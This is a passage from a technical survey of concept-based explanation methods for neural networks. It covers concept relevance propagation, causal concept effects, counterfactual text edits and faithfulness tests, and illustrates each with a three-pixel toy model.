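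They also plot the pictures so that those with similar contributions lie close together. This applies SpRAy's idea to concepts instead of heatmap cells, and it comes close to the meta-explanation that Samek and Müller asked for, which would aggregate attributions and describe the model in understandable terms. It also avoids one of SpRAy's weaknesses, because CRAFT averages activations over positions before factorising them, so a copyright tag would count as the same concept wherever it appeared.

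### Relevance that passes through one concept

Layer-wise relevance propagation already gives every hidden unit a score on its way from the output to the pixels. An ordinary heatmap adds all these streams together. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, keep them apart by blocking all but the chosen units in one layer. The relevance that unit k passes down to unit i becomes

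δₖ · Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where δₖ is 1 for the units the analyst keeps and 0 for the rest. Everything else is LRP as before. For image A, keeping the two stripe units gives the heatmap (2, 0, 0), and keeping the grass unit gives (0, 0, 0.5). Together they make up the original heatmap, (2, 0, 0.5). For image C, the stripe heatmap is empty.

An ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker, mainly highlighted the head, with its black eye and red stripe. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) separated channels for red spots, black eyes, stripes and dots, and showed that the dotted texture of the plumage contributed most. Someone who saw only the heatmap would probably have named a feature of the head instead.

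Achtibat and colleagues interpret a channel by looking at the pictures in which it was most relevant, rather than those in which it was most active. For example, several channels relevant to the prediction for a watermarked picture of a safe responded to white strokes in general, but the pictures in which they were most relevant showed that the network used them to detect writing. One of these channels also helped the network recognise whistles, mops, screws and can openers, whose pictures had similar watermarks. But the channel also legitimately picked out a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so removing it would have corrected how the network recognised some classes but made it worse at recognising others.

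A concept can even be active in a picture and count against the prediction. In a later layer of the same type of network, four channels responded to buttons and keys and were active on much the same parts of a picture. The channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control", while the one for keyboard layouts counted against it. For "laptop", the reverse was true. A method that reported only which concepts were present would have treated these channels as near-duplicates.

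CRP is cheap, at about one backward pass per concept, but its examples treat each channel as a concept. That assumption fails for the toy model's stripe, which needs two units. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, drop it. They divide the layer's activations into several subspaces at right angles to one another, each of which may involve every unit. The relevance of subspace k is

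Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

where Uₖ projects onto the subspace, a is the activations, and c is the network's response to a change in them. This is amount times sensitivity once more, with a group of directions in place of one. In the toy model, the plane of the two stripe units gets 2 for image A and the grass direction gets 0.5. Because the subspaces are at right angles and leave nothing out, their scores always sum to the layer's total relevance.

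Chormai and colleagues find subspaces of a network's activations by optimising for high relevance. Standard methods such as principal component analysis instead find the directions in which activations vary most, which may include directions that the network doesn't use. Chormai and colleagues split the explanation of one "basketball" prediction into four heatmaps, which they read as the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

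They tested the split by removing the patches each heatmap ranked highest from the picture and measuring how quickly the output fell. On a VGG16 network with LRP, a single heatmap scored 5.97 (lower is better) and the four relevant subspaces scored 2.81. Four random subspaces scored 4.07, so splitting at random gave more than half of the improvement. Optimising for activation alone gave 3.20, and on a newer network, NFNet, it did exactly as well as optimising for relevance. The method clearly separates parts of the picture, but taking the network's response into account improves the separation less than the theory might suggest.

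### Combining concepts with black-box methods

Everything so far requires access to the network's layers. LIME requires only its outputs, and two methods have tried to bring concepts to it.

*CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk) combines LIME with TCAV. For each of LIME's masked copies of the picture, it records the concept sensitivity as well as the class output. It then fits a linear model to each set of results, which gives every super-pixel one weight for the class and one for the concept. The concept dependency score is the correlation between the two sets of weights, multiplied by the concept sensitivity of the whole picture. Although the LIME half treats the network as a black box, the TCAV half needs a layer's activations and gradients.

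A deeper problem is that CAVLI uses sensitivity to find where the concept is, but sensitivity doesn't measure presence, as image C shows. Every masked copy of image A has a stripe sensitivity of 2.83, so the concept weights would all be zero and the correlation undefined. Shukla and colleagues ran their ImageNet tests at the penultimate layer, and the same thing happens there in any network that is linear from that layer to the class score. At that layer, the method can produce a usable map for such a network only from a nonlinear output, such as a probability.

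Their results for zebras are also hard to interpret. In their table, grassland has a higher average score than stripes on GoogLeNet (0.26 against 0.17) and ResNet (0.26 against 0.23), but the accompanying text describes stripes as the highest on both. TCAV ranks stripes first on both networks. Even a high correlation would show only that the concept and the evidence are in the same part of the image. A zebra's horse-like outline and its stripes, for example, occupy the same super-pixels.

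*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) introduced UnCLE, which uses only the inputs and outputs of the model under study. UnCLE first lists the concepts in the input, such as the objects in a photograph or the topics of a film review. A generative model then produces versions of the input that keep some concepts and remove others. A language model does this by rewriting the text, and an image generator by painting objects out of the photograph. UnCLE runs the model under study on all the versions and passes the results to LIME or another existing method, which needs no change. Besides attributions, it can produce rules of the form "any picture with these objects gets this label" and counterfactuals, which state what would have to change for the label to change.

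Painting a concept out avoids the artefact that occlusion produced in image C, where blacking out a pixel created a stripe. A generator instructed to remove stripes would leave C unchanged. In image A, it would make the two pixels alike, and the output would drop by 2.

Liu and colleagues checked the generated versions automatically, and on average 96.8% had the required concepts and lacked the forbidden ones. This check doesn't cover features that nobody listed. A generator that removes a child from a photograph may also alter the light or the background, and any effect of those changes on the prediction would be wrongly attributed to the child.

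They then masked the parts of the input that each explanation ranked highest. Masking concepts lowered the model's confidence more than masking the original super-pixels or words did, by an average of 16 percentage points for LIME and 15 for Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. Some of that difference may arise because an object often covers more of a picture than a super-pixel does. The generator also makes UnCLE slow. Simpler methods gave more accurate explanations when computing time was short, and UnCLE overtook them only when it had more time.

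### The concept, its place and its amount

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these parts in one automatic procedure. A language model generates candidate visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model searches for them in the class's pictures. ConEx keeps attributes that occur in at least 15% of the pictures and whose combined regions overlap enough with the object. The second condition favours parts of the object over accidental cues beside it, so it would probably exclude a copyright tag. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

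For each concept, ConEx subtracts the average activations of other segments from those of segments that show the concept. It uses the resulting vector to draw a concept map, much as Visual-TCAV does, and multiplies the map by LRP's relevance scores. A place lights up only if the network both recognised the concept there and used what it found. To measure the amount, ConEx blanks out the concept's region and records the relative drop in the class's probability:

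weight = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

The final heatmap is the sum of the concept heatmaps, each multiplied by its weight. On ImageNet pictures with a ResNet50, removing pixels in the order this heatmap ranks them gave a score of 8.49 (lower is better), compared with 9.53 for the best of eight ordinary heatmap methods. ConEx also improved other methods when Elisha and colleagues used them in place of LRP; SHAP's score, for example, fell from 15.49 to 9.84. Locating the named concepts therefore seems to help even a reader who only wants a heatmap.

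A concept's weight is less specific than its name. Blanking out a yellow beak removes its colour, its shape and anything else in the region, so "yellow beak" and "curved beak" would get almost the same weight. ConEx also produces heatmaps for single pictures only with convolutional networks. For vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches that all exchange information, it offers only class-wide explanations.

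For one image, then, a concept method and an attribution method together yield a short list of concepts, with a place and an amount for each. The toy model's list, with places from CRP, looks like this:

| Image | Concept | Contribution | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stripe | 2 | x₁ |
| A | Grass | 0.5 | x₃ |
| C | Stripe | 0 | none |
| C | Grass | 0.5 | x₃ |

The heatmap of A alone, (2, 0, 0.5), is the same for the stripe detector as for a model that only adds up brightness, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. The list differs between the two models because no direction in the brightness model separates striped images from plain ones. Stripes can therefore get no credit in that model, and the 2 points would go to brightness instead.

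The place is less informative than the name here, since it marks only the bright pixel although a stripe needs both.

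## Did the concept cause the prediction, or only occur alongside the cause?

The stripe direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 came from pictures that had the same grass with and without stripes. Analysts rarely find pictures that match so well. Suppose every striped example shows bright grass and no plain one shows any. The three hidden units of the toy model, two for stripes and one for grass, are then (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) for the striped pictures and (0, 0, 0) for the plain ones. The difference between the averages is (0.5, 0.5, 1), which has length 1.22, so the "stripe" direction becomes

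v = (0.5, 0.5, 1)/1.22

Its largest entry is for grass. A linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap finds the same direction.

A second model has the same hidden units, but its output is just c, the grass unit. Stripes don't affect its output, yet its stripe sensitivity is 1/1.22 = 0.82 for every picture. Its TCAV score for stripes is therefore 1, the same as for the original model. The significance test doesn't detect the error, because as long as the random pictures have less grass on average than the striped ones, the stripe direction has a positive grass component in every run and the score is always 1.

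In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call such a vector entangled. By their definition, which can also be used as a test, a stripe vector is entangled with grass if pictures with grass lie further along it than pictures without. Here a plain picture with grass lies 0.82 along the "stripe" direction, and one without lies at 0. They found that entanglement made the TCAV results for a skin cancer classifier impossible to interpret. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" in photographs of celebrities are similar because both mostly occur in pictures of men.

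One remedy is to collect plain pictures that also have grass. The direction is then (1, 1, 0)/√2 again, and the second model's stripe sensitivity is 0. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* instead adjusts the vectors afterwards, with a penalty that pushes different concepts' directions towards right angles. Both remedies require the analyst to think of grass as a possible confounder. The second may also distort the result if the network represents two concepts in overlapping directions. If stripes and grass always occur together in the example pictures, both concepts have the same examples and the same vector, so no adjustment can separate them.

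### Scoring correlated concepts together

*ICON decomposition* scores a list of concepts at once. It measures what share of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, after accounting for the other concepts and the correct label. It first uses partial least squares to find the combination of concepts and the combination of hidden units that vary together most strongly, subtract them, and repeat. Within each combination, ICON then takes the concepts in order of weight, starting with the largest. It assigns the first concept all the variance that concept can explain, and each later concept only the variance it adds. ICON reports the remaining variance as unexplained.

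Suppose stripes and grass have a correlation of 0.6. Taken alone, stripes seem to explain 0.6² = 36% of the variance in the second model's output. ICON selects grass first and, because grass explains all of the variance, attributes none to stripes.

This rule can also understate a concept's importance. In the original model, a stripe adds 2 to the output and grass adds 1. If both vary equally and independently, stripes explain 80% of the variance and grass 20%. With a correlation of 0.6, ICON's rule gives stripes 91% and grass 9%, although the model hasn't changed. We can't determine from the data how to divide the variance that the two concepts share, and ICON's rule was chosen to reduce false alarms.

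A test of ICON used simulated images with 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the network's activations. At the penultimate layer, ICON's error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the concepts' true shares of influence and 1 is complete disagreement. The best of seven other methods had an error of 0.39. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear classifiers trained on one concept at a time gave the irrelevant concepts 8 to 12 times as much importance as they did at 0. ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much.

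In a skin cancer test, the researchers audited a network trained only on pictures without a microscope lens. In the audit pictures, the lens occurred mostly with melanoma, with correlations of up to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear classifiers assigned it up to 12%. When the researchers trained networks on pictures with the lens in up to 90% of melanomas, ICON's figure for the final layer rose to 43%.

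They also examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the final layer mainly to the person's sex. The researchers then trained a new network on a subsample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and it reached only 53.3% accuracy. This suggests the scans offered little else to learn, though a smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

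ICON assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly, so a large unexplained share may mean that the list lacks a concept or that the network encodes a listed one nonlinearly. The method is also observational, because it analyses the pictures without changing anything. Its inventors therefore recommend using other methods to test the concepts it identifies.

### Switching a concept on and off

The direct test is to change the concept and see what the model does. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as

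CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here E is an average over images, and "do" means that somebody sets the concept C to present or absent and leaves everything else alone. Without the "do", the formula would compare pictures that happen to have the concept with pictures that don't, and would include the effect of whatever accompanies it. The grass example shows the difference:

| | Original model, 2a + 2b + c | Second model, c alone |
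|---|---|---|
| Stripe sensitivity, from the unmatched pictures | 2.45 | 0.82 |
| Average output with stripes minus average without | 3 | 1 |
| Causal effect of stripes | 2 | 0 |

Goyal and colleagues first measured a concept's effect on images they could draw both with and without the concept. They trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and made one colour more common in one class. They also pasted the same object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, more often in one class than the other. The second column of the table shows the percentage of images in each class that have the concept.

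| Concept | Percentage of each class | True effect | Estimate from generated images | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60 and 40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99 and 50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60 and 40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99 and 50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99 and 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

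TCAV hardly distinguishes 0.33 from 0.69, which is expected because it doesn't measure the size of an effect. The first row is a real failure, however, because TCAV scored colour well above the neutral 0.5 even though colour had no effect on the classifier.

The estimates come from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild images from them. Goyal and colleagues also gave it labels for the class and the concept. It decodes the same random code twice, once with the concept on and once with it off, and the classifier scores both images. A second version encodes a real image and decodes it with the concept flipped, so it can explain single predictions. It was less accurate in the strongly biased cases, estimating 0.30 for the red bars whose true effect was 0.58.

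The generator learns from the same biased pictures as the classifier, so it may add cars when the analyst asks only for bicycles. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. Switching the class itself on and off should have a large effect on the prediction, and switching a meaningless random label should have none. A generator that fails either check probably gives badly wrong estimates, but one that passes both may still change one concept along with another.

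Newer generators make more realistic changes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces one with a built-in layer of concepts that users can turn on or off. It is designed to keep the rest of the image unchanged while preserving correlations between features. These aims can conflict. If stripes and grass often appear together, a generator that preserves the correlation may also add grass when it adds stripes, and the change in the prediction would no longer be the effect of stripes alone.

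### Edited restaurant reviews

People can edit a text by hand to change one concept and leave the rest alone. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambience or noise). A worker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keep the complaint about a rude waiter. Each text then received five other ratings as a check, and 99% of the edits had made the intended change. With the edits, the collection grew to 15,089 texts.

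For each pair of texts, the difference between a model's two outputs is the effect of that change on that review. Averaged over reviews, these differences can also show whether a model's predictions shift as much as human ratings do. Changing the service from bad to good raised human ratings by an average of 0.98 stars, but raised the predictions of a BERT language model by 1.42. For food, the average increases were close, at 1.84 stars for human ratings and 1.90 for BERT's predictions.

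Abraham and colleagues then tested how well explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited review. Their baseline finds a different review with the aspects that the edited one should have, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original. To estimate the effect of changing the food from good to bad in a review that also mentions a rude waiter, it might use a review of another restaurant with bad food and a rude waiter. This baseline beat or tied with every other method, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, on all three measures of error. One method that erases a concept from the model's activations tied with it on the direction of the effects.

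The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV and ConceptSHAP. The baseline takes into account whether the food changes from good to bad or from good to unmentioned, while those two methods return the same scores in either case. But an analyst who wants to know what a particular change would do has little reason to prefer a method that cannot account for it.

A language model can write the edits far more cheaply, as *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) proposes, but it may also change the style or length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for this in *RATE* by rewriting twice. They studied reward models, which score language models' answers. Suppose any rewrite adds 0.3 to the score because it polishes the prose. Comparing an original with its rewrite would mix this 0.3 with the effect of the concept. Instead, the language model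 rewrites the text to remove the concept, then rewrites the result to restore it. Both rewrites include the extra 0.3, so it cancels out when their scores are compared. This assumes that both rewrites have about the same side effects.

### What should change along with the concept?

So far, the ideal has been to change one concept and hold the others fixed. Goyal and colleagues state this as an assumption and note that it fails for mutually exclusive concepts. It can also be the wrong ideal, because making a face look older without letting the hair turn grey may produce an unusual face, and the model's response to it may be poor evidence of how it responds to older people.

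In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) change a concept along with the other concepts it affects. They use a causal graph that specifies how each concept depends on others and on chance. In their graph for job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. To change the gender, they keep every chance factor the same, recalculate all the concepts that depend on gender, and have GPT-4o write the new personal statement. GPT-4o generates the text without randomness, and both versions follow the same template and describe a person with the same background details.

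A human editor would normally change only the name and pronouns. This tests whether the model's output would change if a woman had sent the same application, which is a direct effect. LIBERTy measures the total effect, or how the output would differ if the applicant had been a woman all along, with whatever education and career would have followed under the causal graph. An explanation that is accurate for one effect can still be wrong about the other.

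Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on job applications, descriptions of symptoms and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. The error in the table is the distance between a method's estimated effects and the true effects. The order score is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes affects an output more, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error (0 is best) | Order score (1 is best) |
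|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the activations (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Edits by language models had done better than searching for similar texts on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because language models imitate human edits well, and human edits were the standard in that test. The new test may favour the search methods, because the texts they find come from the same graph and text generator as the correct answers. A combination of ConceptSHAP and TCAV, which ranks concepts for a whole model, found only one of the three most important concepts in each of the two examples Toker and colleagues present.

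LIBERTy can use a known graph because its texts are synthetic. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) builds a causal graph into an explanation of an existing classifier. It trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the concepts in an input and the classifier's score. The surrogate computes each concept from the concepts that point to it in the graph, plus an outside factor specific to that concept, and computes the score in the same way. To explain one prediction, the surrogate sets a concept to present or absent and recalculates the score.

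In a fraud detection example, "suspicious device" contributed most to the score. The absence of a good customer history made other warning signs more likely, and the graph showed these links, which a plain list of contributions would not. Moreira and colleagues call these contributions total effects, but they also describe holding the other concepts' predictions fixed while recalculating the score. Taken literally, that would leave out the effects that pass through other concepts.

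The surrogate's scores matched those of a bird classifier with 98.8% fidelity (100% minus the average error), but that surrogate received the classifier's score as an input. Without that input, fidelity was 94.3%, about the same as the 93.9% for a surrogate with no causal links between concepts. Fidelity therefore provides no evidence that the causal links are right. The links come from experts or from algorithms that infer a graph from data. The method also requires that the list of concepts be complete and that outside factors be independent of each other.

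*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* combines a causal graph with a generator that turns concepts into inputs, so the answers come from the original classifier instead of a surrogate. Its score is the probability of sufficiency. For inputs that lack the concept and get the answer "no", this is the probability that adding the concept would have changed the answer to "yes". If the analyst doesn't know exactly how the concepts influence each other, the framework can give a range of probabilities. The result still depends on the graph and the generator, and the paper's authors stress that readers must interpret an explanation under the same assumptions that produced it.

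### Which concepts are enough?

Changing one concept at a time can miss concepts that matter when either one alone is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose the original model predicts "zebra" whenever its output exceeds 0.5, and its output for a striped picture with bright grass is 3. Removing the stripes lowers the output to 1, and removing the grass lowers it to 2, so neither removal changes the prediction, although removing both would.

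Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore look for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that is enough to keep the answer the same, whichever of the other concepts the analyst erases. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer. "Smallest" means that no concept in the set is superfluous, so one picture can have several such sets of different sizes. For the striped picture with grass, they depend on the threshold:

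| Output needed for "zebra" | Enough to keep the answer | Erasure changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | {stripe} or {grass} | {stripe, grass} |
| Above 1.5 | {stripe} | {stripe} |
| Above 2.5 | {stripe, grass} | {stripe} or {grass} |

With n concepts there are 2ⁿ sets, and Canizales and colleagues used lists of 150 to 300 concepts. To test each set with only one run of the later layers, they assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original answer. The assumption fails if a concept is evidence against the class, as keyboard layouts were for "remote control".

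The method can return too many sets to read. For satellite pictures of lakes that a network mistook for pasture, one version found an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets per picture. Canizales and colleagues therefore count how often each set recurs across pictures with the same outcome, and report that a few short sets cover most of the pictures. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships, as was "forest" for some pictures of deer. These results suggest that the network relies on the surroundings, unless the vectors for "harbour" and "forest" also contain information about the ships and deer.

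That condition matters because this method erases concepts from the activations, not from the picture. Take the second model, which responds only to grass, and the entangled stripe vector. For a striped picture with activations (1, 0, 1), removing everything along that vector leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0). This also removes the grass activation, so the output falls from 1 to 0. Even though the analyst did intervene, they would wrongly conclude that stripes were necessary for the model's output.

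Canizales and colleagues' own erasure method reduces this problem by keeping the measured amounts of the other concepts fixed. If the list includes a correct grass vector, the method changes the activations to (−0.5, −1.5, 1), and the second model's output correctly stays at 1. But no picture can produce negative values in these units. The original model outputs −3 for these activations, whereas it would output 1 if the stripe were removed from the picture.

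## How is an explanation checked against the model?

An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computes. We can check any explanation of the three-pixel model against its formula, 2|x₁ − x₂| + x₃. Nobody can read a full-sized network this way, so researchers rely on indirect tests. They designed most of these tests for heatmaps and later adapted some to concepts.

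### Deleting what the heatmap marks

If a heatmap ranks the pixels correctly, deleting the highest-scoring pixels first should make the output fall quickly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two scores. The deletion score is the area under the output curve as the pixels disappear, so lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the curve as the pixels return to an empty or blurred picture, so higher is better. An older test checked whether the heatmap's peak fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. That test penalises a heatmap for marking the road in a picture of a car, even if the classifier uses the road.

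Image A, (1, 0, 0.5), has the heatmap (2, 0, 0.5). Blacking out x₁, then x₃, then x₂ lowers the output from 2.5 to 0.5, then 0 and 0. A heatmap that ranked the grass first would give 2.5, 2, 0 and 0, which has a larger area under the curve, so the first heatmap correctly scores better. But the model that only adds up brightness, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, produces the same two curves, so the test can confirm that x₁ matters most without showing why.

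Deletion also creates the artefact that affected occlusion. In image C, (1, 1, 0.5), only the grass contributes to the output, so the best order deletes it first. The output then falls from 0.5 to 0, but it rises to 2 when blacking out one of the two white pixels creates a stripe, and returns to 0 when the other is blacked out. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a similar problem with insertion. If the first pixels added to a plain canvas form an oval, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon, so they start from a blurred picture instead. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer what was in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

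The two scores can favour different heatmaps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion tests the model close to the original picture, while insertion starts far from it. In its experiments, sharper heatmaps did better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion.

### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that looks the same for a trained network and an untrained one can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*). In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled training labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

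The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap no matter how many layers were randomized. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses neither a model nor training data. These heatmaps can still look convincing because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

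Randomising several blocks of layers scrambled the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the bird remained visible in their heatmaps. The toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose its output weights of 2, 2 and 1 are replaced with the random numbers −1.6, 0.4 and −0.3. Gradient times input for image A changes from (2, 0, 0.5) to (−1.6, 0, −0.15). Both non-zero scores change sign, but a heatmap of absolute values still shows a bright x₁, a faint x₃ and a black x₂. Pixel x₂ is zero in the image, so its score is zero whatever the weights are.

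The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. Passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights, not that it describes their effect correctly.

### Three models with the same score

Readers can't reliably answer some questions from a heatmap, however well it passes these tests. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near one input. This person might ask whether the output would rise if a certain feature increased, or whether that feature affects the output at all.

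Their theorem applies to methods with two properties. First, the scores obey the sum rule. Second, if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if the method were applied to its function alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different straight-line behaviour further away. Reasonably large networks of max(0, ·) units meet this condition.

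Now take any two behaviours near the input, such as "rising" and "falling", and any rule that uses the attribution to decide between them. A hit means correctly reporting "falling", and a false alarm means reporting it when the model is rising. The theorem states that

lowest hit rate ≤ highest false-alarm rate

where each rate is the worst case over all models with the behaviour concerned. Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would do as well.

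An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Integrated gradients | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(4x, 3 − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The sum rule forces all three scores to be 1, although the first model is rising at the input, the second is flat and the third is falling. The score correctly describes the difference between the input and the baseline, but it doesn't show whether more of the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature is irrelevant. The gradient does distinguish the three models, but it is reliable only for very small changes.

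The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested typical networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image test was harsh because it concerned the effect of single pixels, and few people read a heatmap that closely.

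An alternative is to run the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels would move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases where it would, without false alarms.

The argument also applies to integrated gradients for concept amounts, not just pixels, if the layers after the concepts are flexible enough. When the concepts come from the penultimate layer, what follows usually isn't flexible enough, because the class score is a weighted sum. A positive contribution from a positive amount then does mean that more of the concept would raise the score.

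Correlated features create a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If stripes and grass always appear together, one training run may produce a model that relies on stripes, and the next may produce an equally accurate model that relies on grass. A ranking faithful to each model must then change between runs.

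### Tests that disagree

Faithfulness tests can also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared three accepted criteria. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of altering the input. Sufficiency measures how much the output drops when only the top features remain, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output drops when the top features are deleted, so a large drop is good.

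Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Deleting a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations each pick out two top features:

| Scores | Top features | Infidelity (low is best) | Drop when only these remain (low is best) | Drop when these are deleted (high is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
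| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The second explanation ranks above the third on sufficiency but below it on comprehensiveness. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output. Its features work in combination, as stripes and a horse's shape might when a model recognizes a zebra.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that asking for a "faithful" explanation is not specific enough, and that the right criterion depends on what the explanation is supposed to claim. A similar choice arises between finding sets of concepts that are enough to keep an answer and finding sets whose erasure changes it. For example, lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Before testing whether those reasons are faithful, someone must decide whether "principal" means that the reasons were enough for the rejection or that the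 applicant would have succeeded without them.

### Deleting concepts instead of pixels

The deletion and insertion tests need little change to work on concepts. Fel and colleagues rebuild a layer's activations from the concept amounts. For deletion, they set the amounts to zero one at a time, starting with the most important concept, and record the output. For insertion, they start with all the amounts at zero and restore them. A third test removes random sets of concepts and checks whether the drop in the output correlates with the removed concepts' importance.

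For image A, removing stripes and then grass lowers the output from 2.5 to 0.5 and then to 0. If the list contains only stripes, the rebuilt activations give an output of 2, which falls to 0 when the stripes are removed. The deletion curve is perfect even though the explanation leaves out the grass, because the test never compares the rebuilt output with the original 2.5.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests for two other reasons. First, it is unclear how to delete one concept completely without affecting the others, whether by painting over pixels, zeroing weights or zeroing concept amounts. Second, deletion may produce an input or activations unlike any the network has encountered, in which case its output means little.

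### Computing the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja use a stricter definition, under which an explanation is completely faithful if someone could use it to work out the model's output for every input. Testing this requires a surrogate, a function that takes the explanation and returns a predicted output. The closer these predictions are to the model's real outputs, the more faithful the explanation is.

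The surrogate stands for the calculation that a reader has to do in their head, so Kumar and Ahuja argue that it should be simple. They also argue that it should use everything in the explanation, including the importance scores, and that its predictions should be tested on all classes, not only the winning one. They find that two earlier measures meet none of these three requirements. The measure introduced with ICE, a method that factorises activations much as CRAFT does, rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the rest of the network on them. ConceptSHAP's completeness measure trains a small network to rebuild the activations. In Kumar and Ahuja's test, this network had a million parameters, too many for a reader to do the calculation mentally. Neither measure uses the importance scores, so incorrect scores don't affect how an explanation is rated.

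Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the score of class i with a weighted sum:

predicted scoreᵢ = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (amount of concept k)

For image A, adding 2.83 × 0.71 for stripes and 1 × 0.5 for grass gives the correct 2.5. With stripes alone, the prediction is 2, so leaving out grass now counts as an error. A weighted sum is enough because SURF tests only the final layer, which is itself a weighted sum.

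SURF reports both the average absolute error in the class scores and half the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja use both because probabilities mostly reflect the winning class, while an average over all the class scores can hide an error in the winning class's score.

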